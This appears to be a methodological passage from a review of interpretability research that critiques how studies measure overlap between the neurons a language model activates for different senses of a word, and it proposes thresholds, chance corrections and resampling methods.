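A firing-share rule produces one active set for a whole sense instead of one for each sentence. Ait Hou and Hwa apply it to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, counting a feature as active for a word if it fires in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the two senses. SAE features are usually exactly zero when off, so any nonzero value can count as firing. Applying the rule to neurons requires first using one of the other rules to define when a neuron fires.

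The firing-share rule is also sensitive to the number of sentences per sense, which ranges from 5 to 15 in Ait Hou and Hwa's data. Suppose a neuron fires in a random 20% of all sentences. With ten sentences, it must fire in at least four to pass, and the probability of that happening by chance is 12%. With five sentences, it needs only two, and the probability rises to 26%. Rare senses will therefore tend to have more spurious active neurons unless every sense has the same number of sentences.

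### The median rule

For neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a version of the top-$k$ rule in which a neuron is active if its absolute activation is above the median for that sentence. Half of the neurons in every layer are therefore active, or 1,536 per layer in GPT-2, regardless of the sentence or how sparse its activations are.

The rule has no parameter that someone could adjust to get the result they wanted. It works without calibration in all nine models, and a pair of sentences can't have a higher overlap just because one of its active sets is larger.

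The problem with this threshold is that most of the neurons it counts as active can have negative activations. Suppose, for illustration, that the inputs to GELU in one layer follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The median absolute activation is then about 0.12, and about 77% of the "active" neurons have a negative activation, between −0.12 and −0.17. A neuron at −0.13 therefore counts as active, while one at +0.11 does not. The real distribution differs from layer to layer, but the same thing will happen wherever most inputs are moderately negative.

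Each neuron in the set counts equally, so the neurons that respond strongly have little influence on the result. Two sentences could share none of their 50 strongest neurons and still overlap almost completely, since those 50 are only 3% of the 1,536. A change of sense that mainly affects strong activations would barely lower the overlap. Taking the absolute value also treats positive and negative activations alike, which is a serious fault in the gated LLaMA models.

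None of this overturns Ait Hou and Hwa's main finding, because they report the same order of the four kinds of pair for cosine similarity, which uses no threshold. But their overlap of active sets is best read as describing the upper half of a layer's neurons, ranked by activation, and most of those neurons may be doing very little.

### How many neurons a model needs

The preserved-loss rule tests how much of that upper half matters by removing neurons and measuring the change in loss. In the table, $L$ is the loss of the intact model and $L_k$ is its loss when each layer keeps only its $k$ strongest neurons at each token. Finding the smallest sufficient set would require trying every combination of neurons, so researchers rank them by activation and look for the smallest $k$ that satisfies the rule.

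Tigges and colleagues did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token had a total of 4,096 neurons. Keeping the 320 strongest and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. The median rule would have kept 2,048.

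The figure of 320 excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted. Ranking the neurons of both kinds of expert together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The same follow-up applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons.

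| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As models get larger, a fixed $k$ covers a smaller part of what the model needs, while a fixed percentage includes more that it can do without. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 50% of the neurons would count as active under the median rule, although 21.5% are enough to keep the loss within the limit. A difference in overlap between a small and a large model could therefore come from the rule alone, which makes it hard to compare overlap across model sizes.

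These percentages also aren't comparable to the 92.73% zeros of Nemotron-H. Removing an exact zero changes nothing, whereas the weak neurons of Qwen3.6 had small effects that added up to a higher loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar collective effect in Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the strongest neurons, the error in the layer's output was larger than the output's own variance. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original than when they replaced the MLPs with transcoders, which are learned sparse substitutes for MLP layers. Some of the damage from removing weak neurons is therefore systematic, and a linear map can correct it.

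For a study of word senses, the main weakness of the preserved-loss rule is that it averages the loss over ordinary text, where most predictions depend little on the sense of an ambiguous word. Removing a neuron that separates the two senses of "bank" could therefore have no visible effect on the average. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of activations that can be removed varies widely between tasks. LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, kept 99% of its performance with 83% of its neuron activations removed on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but with only 51% removed on WinoGrande, which tests the use of context to work out what an ambiguous expression refers to. WinoGrande had the lowest share of the ten tasks and is the closest to choosing a word sense. It would be better to measure the loss on predictions that depend on the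 sense, such as the word after "The fisherman took his rod to the bank of the".

If the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends "bank" to different experts in two sentences, most of the neurons that run in one sentence do not run in the other, and no threshold can make them overlap. A low overlap may then reflect little besides the routing. The follow-up found that expert neurons in two such models looked unusually selective, but mostly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Researchers should therefore report how many experts two sentences share and compute neuron overlap within the shared experts.

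### Reporting a range of thresholds

Conclusions about individual neurons depend on whether researchers include weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used texts from the whole range. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

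The same can happen with overlap. The example below uses invented activations for a layer of ten neurons on three sentences: one with "bank" in the financial sense, one with "bank" in the river sense, and one with "lender".

| Neuron | "bank" (money) | "bank" (river) | "lender" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 |
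| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

With a threshold of 5, each sentence has two active neurons. The financial "bank" shares both with "lender" and neither with the river "bank", so meaning seems to determine which neurons are active. With a threshold of 0.5, each sentence has five active neurons. The financial "bank" now shares three with the river "bank" and only two with "lender", so word form seems to matter more. Both results are correct, but it takes more than one threshold to show that the strong activations in this layer follow meaning and the weaker ones follow word form.

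Researchers should therefore compute the overlap at several thresholds and plot it for all four kinds of sentence pair. The top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a layer would be a sensible range. In GPT-2 this runs from 31 neurons to 1,536, the number the median rule selects, so the results remain comparable with Ait Hou and Hwa's. Each threshold needs its own estimate of chance overlap, which rises steeply with the size of the sets. Repeating the analysis with a separate cut-off for each neuron would help check that the pattern does not come from a few neurons that activate strongly at every token. If the curves for cross-sense and synonym pairs cross, researchers should report where. They should also fix the thresholds before looking at the overlaps, since with six to choose from it is easy to find one that gives the expected answer.

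## Measuring the overlap of two sets of active neurons

Once a threshold has produced an active set for each of two sentences, the next step is to put a number on how much the sets have in common. The usual measures are the Jaccard index $J$, the Dice coefficient $D$ and the overlap coefficient $O$. For active sets $A$ and $B$, they are

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},\qquad O=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

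The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number active in at least one of the sentences. The Dice coefficient divides the number of shared neurons by the average size of the two sets, and the overlap coefficient divides it by the size of the smaller set.

Take a layer of 12 neurons in which neurons 1 to 6 are active at "bank" in a sentence about money and neurons 4 to 9 in a sentence about a river. The sentences share three neurons, and nine are active in at least one of them. Jaccard is therefore 3/9, or 0.33, while Dice and the overlap coefficient are both 0.5. (The worked examples here and below use invented numbers. Chance levels for published studies are new calculations from the sizes of their sets, unless the text names a study as the source.)

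### Sets of different sizes

For a single pair of sentences, Jaccard and Dice carry the same information, because $D=2J/(1+J)$. The overlap coefficient equals Dice when the two sets are the same size, but can be much higher when they are not. If one sentence activates 10 neurons and another activates those 10 and 90 more, the overlap coefficient is 1, Dice is 0.18 and Jaccard is 0.10. Two sets of 50 that share 25 neurons have an overlap coefficient of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33. The unequal sets are therefore more similar than the equal ones by the overlap coefficient, but less similar by Jaccard.

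The overlap coefficient is useful for testing whether the neurons active for one sense are a subset of those active for the other. As a general measure of similarity, it favours small sets, because a sentence with only two active neurons gets the maximum score if the other sentence activates both. Taking the top $k$ neurons for each sentence avoids this bias by making all the sets the same size.

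Earlier studies of languages and grammar used different denominators, so their figures are hard to compare. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) took the 500 neurons most selective for a concept in each language and found that any two languages shared about a sixth of them, which is a Dice coefficient of 0.17 but a Jaccard index of 0.09. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) divided the number of shared neurons by the number belonging to one of the two languages. If English had 1,000 neurons and French 200, with 100 in common, dividing by the English count would give 0.1 and dividing by the French count would give 0.5.

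In *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models*, Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues (2022) reported that the neurons for determiners and those for nouns overlapped by about 54%, but they did not say what this was a percentage of or how much overlap to expect by chance. They suspected that the overlap arose because Arabic attaches the determiner to the noun, so one written word often contains both. The senses of "bank" also share a written form, which could likewise produce overlap.

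### How much overlap chance produces

The Jaccard index of 0.33 in the 12-neuron example is no evidence that the two sentences have anything in common. Each set contains six of the 12 neurons. With two random sets of that size, each neuron would have a one in four chance of being in both, so the sets would share three neurons on average, as they do in the example.

More generally, let each set hold a share $p$ of a layer's $N$ neurons. If the sets are unrelated, about $p^2N$ neurons are in both and $(2p-p^2)N$ are in at least one. The chance value of Jaccard is then

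$$J_0=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

For Dice and the overlap coefficient, the chance value is simply $p$. In a GPT-2 layer of 3,072 neurons, this gives:

| Share active | Active neurons | Shared by chance | Chance Jaccard | Chance Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 61 | 1.2 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 154 | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 307 | 31 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
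| 20% | 614 | 123 | 0.111 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1,536 | 768 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

The median rule of Ait Hou and Hwa makes half of the neurons in every layer active, so the chance level is 0.33 in all nine of their models.

Ecologists had the same problem when measuring how often two species live on the same islands. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that for two species with occurrence probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected Jaccard index under independence is $p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2-p_1p_2)$. If we replace species with sentences and islands with neurons, this is the probability that a neuron active in at least one of the two sentences is active in both, however many such neurons there are. The result is exact if each neuron is active independently with a fixed probability. If the threshold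 rule fixes the size of the sets instead, the expected value is slightly higher. For two sets of six from 12 neurons, it is 0.347 instead of 0.333, but the difference is negligible in a layer of thousands.

To remove the chance component, one can rescale the index so that chance becomes 0 and identical sets stay at 1:

$$J_{\text{corr}}=\frac{J-J_0}{1-J_0}$$

After correction, a Jaccard index of 0.5 becomes 0.25 if half the neurons are active and 0.50 if only 1% are. Chung and colleagues instead subtract the expected value without rescaling, so the highest possible score is 0.67 at the median threshold and 0.995 at 1%, which makes scores at different thresholds harder to compare. Correcting Dice the same way gives different numbers, so it helps to state which index was corrected and to report the raw values too. Ranking the four kinds of sentence pair at a single threshold requires no correction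 if they all have the same $J_0$.

A hypergeometric test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an overlap at least as large as the observed one. If the sets have sizes $a$ and $b$ and share $m$ neurons, this probability is

$$P(X\ge m)=\sum_{i=m}^{\min(a,b)}\frac{\binom{a}{i}\binom{N-a}{b-i}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

In the 12-neuron example, the probability that two random sets share at least three neurons is 72%. At the 1% threshold in GPT-2, where each set has 31 neurons, it is only 0.3%. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, calculated that two random sets of 30 units from 9,984 would share at least one unit only 8.6% of the time.

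An overlap can be statistically significant but only slightly larger than expected by chance. For example, if two sets of 1,536 neurons share 800 neurons instead of the expected 768, their Jaccard index is 0.352 instead of 0.333. The probability of sharing at least that many by chance is about 1%.

The more pairs of sets a study tests, the more likely it is that some overlap heavily by chance, so each pair needs a larger overlap to count as significant. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) looked for the 50 units that best predicted a grammatical category, such as number or case, in each of 43 languages. The units were elements of the vector that a model's last layer outputs, not MLP neurons. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their 50 units. Multilingual BERT has 768 such units, so chance would give 6.5%. The probability of sharing at least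 10 of 50 by chance is 0.08%, which would be strong evidence if only one pair were tested. The study compared 666 pairs of languages for grammatical number, however, and the strictest step of its correction for multiple tests would require a probability below 0.0075%, which takes 12 shared units. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was significant after correction for 40% of the pairs for number and 10% for case.

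They also found less sharing in the large version of another model, XLM-R, than in its base version, and suggested that a smaller model has to reuse more of its units. Part of the difference arises because the large version's vectors have 1,024 elements instead of 768, which lowers the chance level for 50 units from 6.5% to 4.9%.

When a study compares more than two sets, the share of neurons active in several of them can grow by chance as sets are added. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, counted neurons as active if their activation was above zero and sorted them by whether they were active for all translations of a text, several, one or none. The share active for several but not all grew as the number of languages rose from three to nine, which they took to mean that more languages encourage sharing. But if every neuron had an independent 20% chance of being active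 for each translation, this share would still rise from 10% to 56%. The same would happen if a study compared words with three senses to words with nine.

### Neurons that are always or never active

The formula $p/(2-p)$ assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be active. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are active at each word, but 50 of them are the same every time. Two unrelated words share those 50, plus about $50\times50/950=2.6$ of the others. Their union has about 147 neurons, so the chance Jaccard index is 0.36, whereas the formula gives 0.053. Correcting for chance with 0.053 would give two unrelated words a score of 0.32. The hypergeometric test fails for the same reason. Its expected overlap is 10 neurons, so the observed 53 would appear practically impossible by chance.

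Less extreme differences between neurons matter as well. If neuron $i$ is active at a share $p_i$ of words, two unrelated words share on average

$$\sum_i p_i^2=N(\bar p^{\,2}+V)$$

neurons, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the $p_i$ and $V$ is their variance. The simple formula leaves out $V$, so it is too low whenever some neurons fire more often than others. A separate cut-off for each neuron makes the $p_i$ nearly equal on the calibration text and largely removes the problem there.

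Some neurons in real models are almost always active. *VISIT* (2023) found that each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of 4,096 more than 85% of the time. A single such neuron raises the number that two top-100 sets share by chance from 2.4 to 3.1. These neurons had unusually large output vectors but seemed to have little effect on the model's final predictions, so they add to the overlap but provide little information about either word.

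Neurons that never fire also raise the overlap expected by chance, because they shrink the pool of neurons that can be active. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a varied collection of text. If 3% of the neurons in such a layer are active at a word and only 30% ever fire, the active set is a tenth of the usable neurons. The chance Jaccard index is then 0.053 instead of the 0.015 calculated from the full layer.

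### Measuring the baseline

It is safer to measure the chance level on unrelated pairs than to calculate it, because unrelated pairs contain the same always-active and never-active neurons as the pairs of interest. Their average Jaccard index can replace $J_0$ in the corrected index. The two sentences in an unrelated pair also have some real similarities, such as being in English and having a noun at the target token. Including these similarities in the baseline is an advantage, because the researcher wants to know what the shared word or sense adds to them.

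Mueller and colleagues used baselines of this kind in their study of subject-verb agreement. They picked the 30 units that most affected whether a model preferred the correct verb form, and compared these sets across sentence structures. The units again came from vectors of the residual stream's width, not from the wider hidden layers of the MLPs. Overlaps were near zero in an untrained model, so the procedure does not create overlap by itself, but an untrained model may lack the general-purpose neurons that training produces. Units that affected common word pairs or plausible adjectives were a better control. They barely overlapped with the agreement units, while the agreement units for different structures overlapped significantly with each other.

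Shuffling the sense labels tests whether the sense makes a difference. Suppose we have ten sentences for each sense of "bank". We compute how much higher the average overlap is for same-sense pairs than for cross-sense pairs. We then shuffle the labels among the 20 sentences and recompute the difference, repeating this thousands of times. Each sentence keeps its set of active neurons, so a neuron that is always active contributes equally to the real and shuffled results. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, which neurons are active depends on the sense or on something that goes with it, such as the topic.

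*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to tasks instead of words. It selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the overlap within and between cognitive domains, using 10,000 shuffles of the domain labels. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) used a hypergeometric test to check whether the neurons for a label in audio and in text overlapped more than random sets, and a shuffle to check whether matching labels overlapped more than mismatched ones. Only the shuffle can rule out neurons that respond to every label as the explanation for the overlap.

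With five sentences per sense, there are only 126 ways to split a word's ten sentences into two groups of five, so shuffling the sentences of a single word cannot give a p-value below about 0.8%. That is too high to remain significant after correcting for hundreds of words and a dozen layers, so the evidence has to be combined across many words.

### Averaging over pairs or pooling each sense

With ten sentences per sense, a researcher can compute the overlap of all 100 cross-sense pairs and average the results, as Ait Hou and Hwa do. Alternatively, the researcher can first build one pooled set for each sense and then compare the two sets. The results can be very different. Imagine 100 neurons that respond to "bank" in either sense, each firing independently in half the sentences, while all other neurons stay silent:

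| Method | Average Jaccard |
|---|---|
| Average over cross-sense pairs | 0.33 |
| Pool neurons that fire in more than 30% of a sense's sentences | 0.71 |
| Pool neurons that fire in any of a sense's sentences | 1.00 |

The average over pairs is low because the neurons are unreliable, not because they distinguish the senses, so same-sense pairs would also score 0.33. Pooling removes this variation between sentences but adds neurons that were active by accident. If a random 10% of a layer is active in each sentence, 65% of the layer is active in at least one of ten sentences, and the Jaccard index expected by chance rises from 0.053 for two single sentences to 0.48 for two such pools. Pooled sets also need a same-sense comparison, which can be made by splitting each sense's sentences into two halves and pooling each half.

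Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used pooled sets for WordNet senses. For each sense, they ranked a model's units by how well their activations separated sentences containing the sense from sentences without the word, and kept the top 1%. Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005 on average. In RoBERTa-large, "chair" as a piece of furniture had an overlap of 0.458 with "table" and 0.361 with "bed". "Chair" as a professorship had an overlap of 0.371 with "fellow" and 0.297 with "director". The fifth-closest concept to the professorship sense had an overlap of 0.241 with it, and the furniture sense was not among the top five, so the two senses of "chair" had an overlap of at most 0.241.

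Suau and colleagues' conclusion that the model takes meaning into account does not necessarily contradict Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that a shared word form matters more than a shared meaning. Suau and colleagues used each unit's highest activation anywhere in the sentence, not its activation at the target word, so a unit that responds to "kitchen" or "sat" could count towards both "chair" and "table". They also listed only the closest of 1,641 concepts, and even an overlap of 0.241 between the two senses of "chair" would be nearly 50 times the chance level.

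Pooled sets can also overlap because they come from the same data. The set for the professorship sense of "chair" overlapped most, at 0.575, with the set for a concept defined by the contrast between the word's two senses, whose positive examples were also sentences about professorships. In *Language Unalignability* (2026), the highest overlap between sets of language neurons was 0.336, between Filipino and a group of five Austronesian languages that included Filipino. A fair comparison of two senses needs pools that share no sentences.

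### Resampling by word

Ait Hou and Hwa's 40,700 cross-sense pairs are not independent observations, because pairs for one word share sentences and some words have more overlap than others. If the average overlap varies between words with a standard deviation of 0.05, and pairs vary around their word's average by the same amount, the standard error of the overall mean for 407 words with 100 pairs each is about 0.0025. Treating all the pairs as independent would give 0.00035, making the confidence interval about seven times too narrow.

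A bootstrap over words avoids this mistake:

1. Compute the average overlap for each word and each kind of pair.
2. Draw 407 words at random with replacement, so that some words appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the values for a word together.
3. Average over the drawn words and record the difference between the kinds of pair, for example cross-sense minus synonym.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval.

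Ait Hou and Hwa also used 10,000 resamples, but describe them as "stratified by word". This normally means resampling within each word, so that all 407 words remain in every resample. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty about these particular words, but not how the result would change with other words. With the standard deviations above, it would be about ten times too narrow for a claim about English words in general. They found the same order for cross-sense and synonym pairs in all nine models, but they tested the models on the same words, so this agreement does not replace resampling the words.

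The bootstrap should resample the noun and verb entries for a word like "brush" together. To also account for the choice of sentences, it should resample sentences within each word rather than pairs of sentences. It must then exclude any pair made of two copies of the same sentence, because the Jaccard index of such a pair is always 1 and would inflate the same-sense average.

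## Comparing how strongly neurons fire

The overlap of two active sets ignores how strongly the neurons in them fire. Take a layer of four neurons with activations (4, 1, 1, 0) at "bank" in a sentence about money and (1, 4, 1, 0) in one about a river. If every activation above zero counts as active, both sentences have the same three active neurons and the Jaccard index is 1. Yet the strongest neuron is a different one each time, so the layer may add something quite different to the residual stream. (As before, examples without a named source use invented numbers.)

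### Measures for a pair of sentences

Cosine similarity, the weighted Jaccard index and magnitude divergence all use the activations themselves. For two lists of activations $a$ and $b$, with $S$ as the set of neurons active in both sentences, they are

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},\qquad J_w=\frac{\sum_i\min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i\max(a_i,b_i)},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}|a_i-b_i|}{|S|}$$

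In the example, the products sum to 9 and each list has a squared length of 18, so the cosine is 0.5. The weighted Jaccard index is the sum of the smaller activation at each neuron divided by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 3/9, or 0.33. If all activations are 0 or 1, it equals the ordinary Jaccard index. Magnitude divergence, which Ait Hou and Hwa report alongside cosine and Jaccard, is the mean difference over the shared neurons. In the example, it is (3 + 3 + 0)/3, or 2. It rises as two sentences become less alike, while the other two measures fall.

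The measures also respond differently to scale. If every neuron fires twice as strongly in one sentence as in the other, the cosine is still 1 but the weighted Jaccard index is 0.5. Cosine is better for comparing only the pattern of activity, and weighted Jaccard is better when the strength of the activity also matters.

In gated layers, cosine has the advantage of accounting for sign. A neuron at +5.28 in one sentence and −5.28 in the other lowers the cosine. The weighted Jaccard index only makes sense for activations of zero or more, but one can still use it in a gated layer by treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do.

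Magnitude divergence has two weaknesses. It leaves out any neuron that is active in only one of the sentences, so a neuron that drops from 9 to 0 when the sense changes has no effect on it, even though researchers comparing senses are looking for changes like this. It also grows with the scale of the activations, so if two layers have the same pattern but the activations in one are twice as large, its divergence is twice as large too.

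Magnitude divergence is unsuitable for comparing layers because it depends on the scale of the activations. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa found that it increases steadily with depth, whereas cosine similarity is lowest in the middle layers and partly recovers afterwards. They attribute the increase to larger differences in activation scale as the representations become more specialised, but larger activations would produce it without any specialisation. Dividing by the average absolute activation of the shared neurons would remove most of this effect. The effect is less of a problem when comparing different kinds of sentence pair within one layer.

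### When one neuron dominates the cosine

Suppose that the fourth neuron has an activation of 20 in both sentences instead of 0, perhaps because it is that strong at every word. The other three neurons differ as much as before, but the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.98:

| Measure | Fourth neuron at 0 | Fourth neuron at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Correlation (centred cosine) | 0 | 0.96 |
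| Rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Magnitude divergence | 2 | 1.5 |

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in real models, a few dimensions with high variance and averages far from zero dominate the cosine similarity between contextual word vectors. Those vectors are hidden states, not MLP activations, but some MLP neurons are also strongly active at almost every word.

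Centring the activations helps here only if it subtracts each neuron's average over a large sample of text. The correlation in the table instead subtracts each sentence's average activation across all its neurons before taking the cosine. For the second pair of lists that average is 6.5, which leaves the fourth neuron at 13.5, still far above the others. If the four neurons average 1, 1, 1 and 20 over the large sample, subtracting those averages turns the lists into (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), and the cosine is 0.

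Subtracting each sentence's own average does solve another problem. When no activation is negative, even unrelated lists of activations can have a high cosine. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, but a correlation of about 0. *Language Unalignability* gives cosines between lists of how often each neuron fires in different languages. In Qwen3-4B, Yami, an Austronesian language of Taiwan, scored 0.890 with its relative Plateau Malagasy and 0.755 with English. Because these frequencies can't be negative, the score of 0.755 doesn't mean that the lists for Yami and English are three-quarters of the way to being identical.

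Even after each neuron's average is subtracted, a neuron that varies more than the others can dominate the cosine. Suppose the fourth neuron has a standard deviation of 5, the others have a standard deviation of 1, and the fourth is at 25 in both sentences, 5 above its average. The centred lists are then (3, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 0, 5), with a cosine of 0.74. Dividing each neuron's value by its standard deviation turns the 5 into a 1 and lowers the cosine to 0.1.

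*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) standardised MLP neurons in this way using about 10 million tokens of text. It correlated pairs of neurons from different models across tokens, whereas a study of senses compares pairs of tokens across neurons, but the standardisation is the same. The text used for standardising has to cover many different words. If it consists only of the "bank" sentences under study, subtracting the averages removes whatever the two senses have in common, and cross-sense similarity comes out at or below zero on average.

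Standardisation can also amplify noise, because it gives neurons that hardly vary the same weight as the rest. Rank correlation avoids this by comparing only the order of the activations. In the table, the rank correlation is 0.5 both times. As *All Bark and No Bite* points out, it also needs no sample of text. Dominant dimensions will still tend to take the highest or lowest ranks, but in a layer of 3,072 neurons, one neuron that always ranks first accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance in ranks.

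*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked phrases by cosine similarity before and after standardisation. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.86 in 19 of 20 combinations of model and sentence set, but only 0.65 for LLaMA 2 on one set of English sentences. The exception would be hard to predict, so it is worth reporting both the raw and the standardised cosine.

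### Measures for a single neuron

A cosine of 0.5 does not say which neurons distinguish the money sense from the river sense. To find out, a researcher compares one neuron's activations across several sentences for each sense. Sense selectivity, which Ait Hou and Hwa use, is the absolute difference between the two mean activations divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\nu_A\,s_A^2+\nu_B\,s_B^2}{\nu_A+\nu_B}}$$

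Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations within the two senses, and $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ are one less than the number of sentences for each sense. This measure is Cohen's $d$. If a neuron has activations of 2, 3 and 4 in three money sentences and 0, 1 and 2 in three river sentences, the means are 3 and 1, both standard deviations are 1, and $d$ is 2. Doubling all the activations doubles both the difference between the means and the standard deviations, so $d$ does not depend on the scale of the layer's activations. It is undefined for a neuron with the same activation in every sentence, such as a ReLU neuron that never fires at "bank".

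AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the activations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen money sentence activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen river sentence, with ties counting as half. In the example, the money sentence has the higher activation in 8 of the 9 comparisons and ties in one, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or 0.94. A neuron whose activations don't depend on the sense has an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of either 0 or 1 means perfect separation.

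Both measures can miss a difference that leaves the average alone. Imagine a gated neuron that is at +5 in half the money sentences, at −5 in the other half, and at 0 in every river sentence. Its mean is 0 for both senses, so $d$ is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, but anyone who sees the activation can tell the sense. The Jensen–Shannon distance detects this because it compares the whole distributions $f_A$ and $f_B$:

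$$D=\sqrt{H(M)-\tfrac12H(f_A)-\tfrac12H(f_B)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(f_A+f_B)$$

$H$ is the entropy in bits. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, as with this gated neuron.

When both distributions are normal and equally wide, the three measures carry the same information, and one can convert between them:

| $d$ | AUROC | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
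| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Whole distributions take much more data to estimate. If a researcher sorts ten activations per sense into very narrow bins, nearly every activation lands in its own bin and the distance is close to 1, even for a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the sense.

Suau and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 sentences for each side of a comparison. They scored each unit by average precision, a metric related to AUROC that measures how well ranking sentences by activation puts those with the concept first. When the task was to tell sentences with a word in a given sense from sentences without the word, GPT-2 Large had a unit scoring at least 0.997 for 202 of 1,344 concepts. When the other sentences contained the same word in a different sense, it had a unit scoring at least 0.985, a lower threshold, for only 10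 of 297 concepts. No model in the study had such a unit for more than 17 of the 297. A unit that looks like a detector for a sense may therefore be detecting the word, and only the second kind of comparison can distinguish the two.

### One neuron, several concepts, different strengths

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that the overlap of active sets overstates how much neurons mix concepts. A neuron may be active for several concepts but at clearly different strengths, in which case its activation still identifies the concept. They suggest that one might even call such a neuron monosemantic. That stretches the term, but a neuron whose activation is always near 2 for the river bank and near 6 for the financial one does distinguish the senses, even though it belongs to both active sets.

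To measure this, the 2025 preprint extends the Jensen–Shannon distance to $k$ concepts, divides it by $\sqrt{\log_2 k}$ to keep it between 0 and 1, and averages it over the neurons of a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the average was between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets covering topics, emotions, parts of speech and types of name. For parts of speech, all four classes shared about 38% of their 80 most active neurons, but the average distance was 0.34, so activation strength carried some information that the overlap left out. The preprint also includes two sets of film reviews with only two classes, positive and negative, which is closer to a comparison of two senses. The average distances there were 0.26 and 0.18, which correspond to a $d$ of about 0.4 to 0.6 for normal distributions.

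SAE features scored higher, up to 0.71, but a scoring rule may account for part of this. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a distance of 1 to any unit that fires for only one concept. A feature that fires in 1% of the sentences for one of two concepts and never for the other therefore scores 1, but would score about 0.07 if the distance included its zero activations. SAE features are usually inactive, so the rule raises their scores more than those of neurons.

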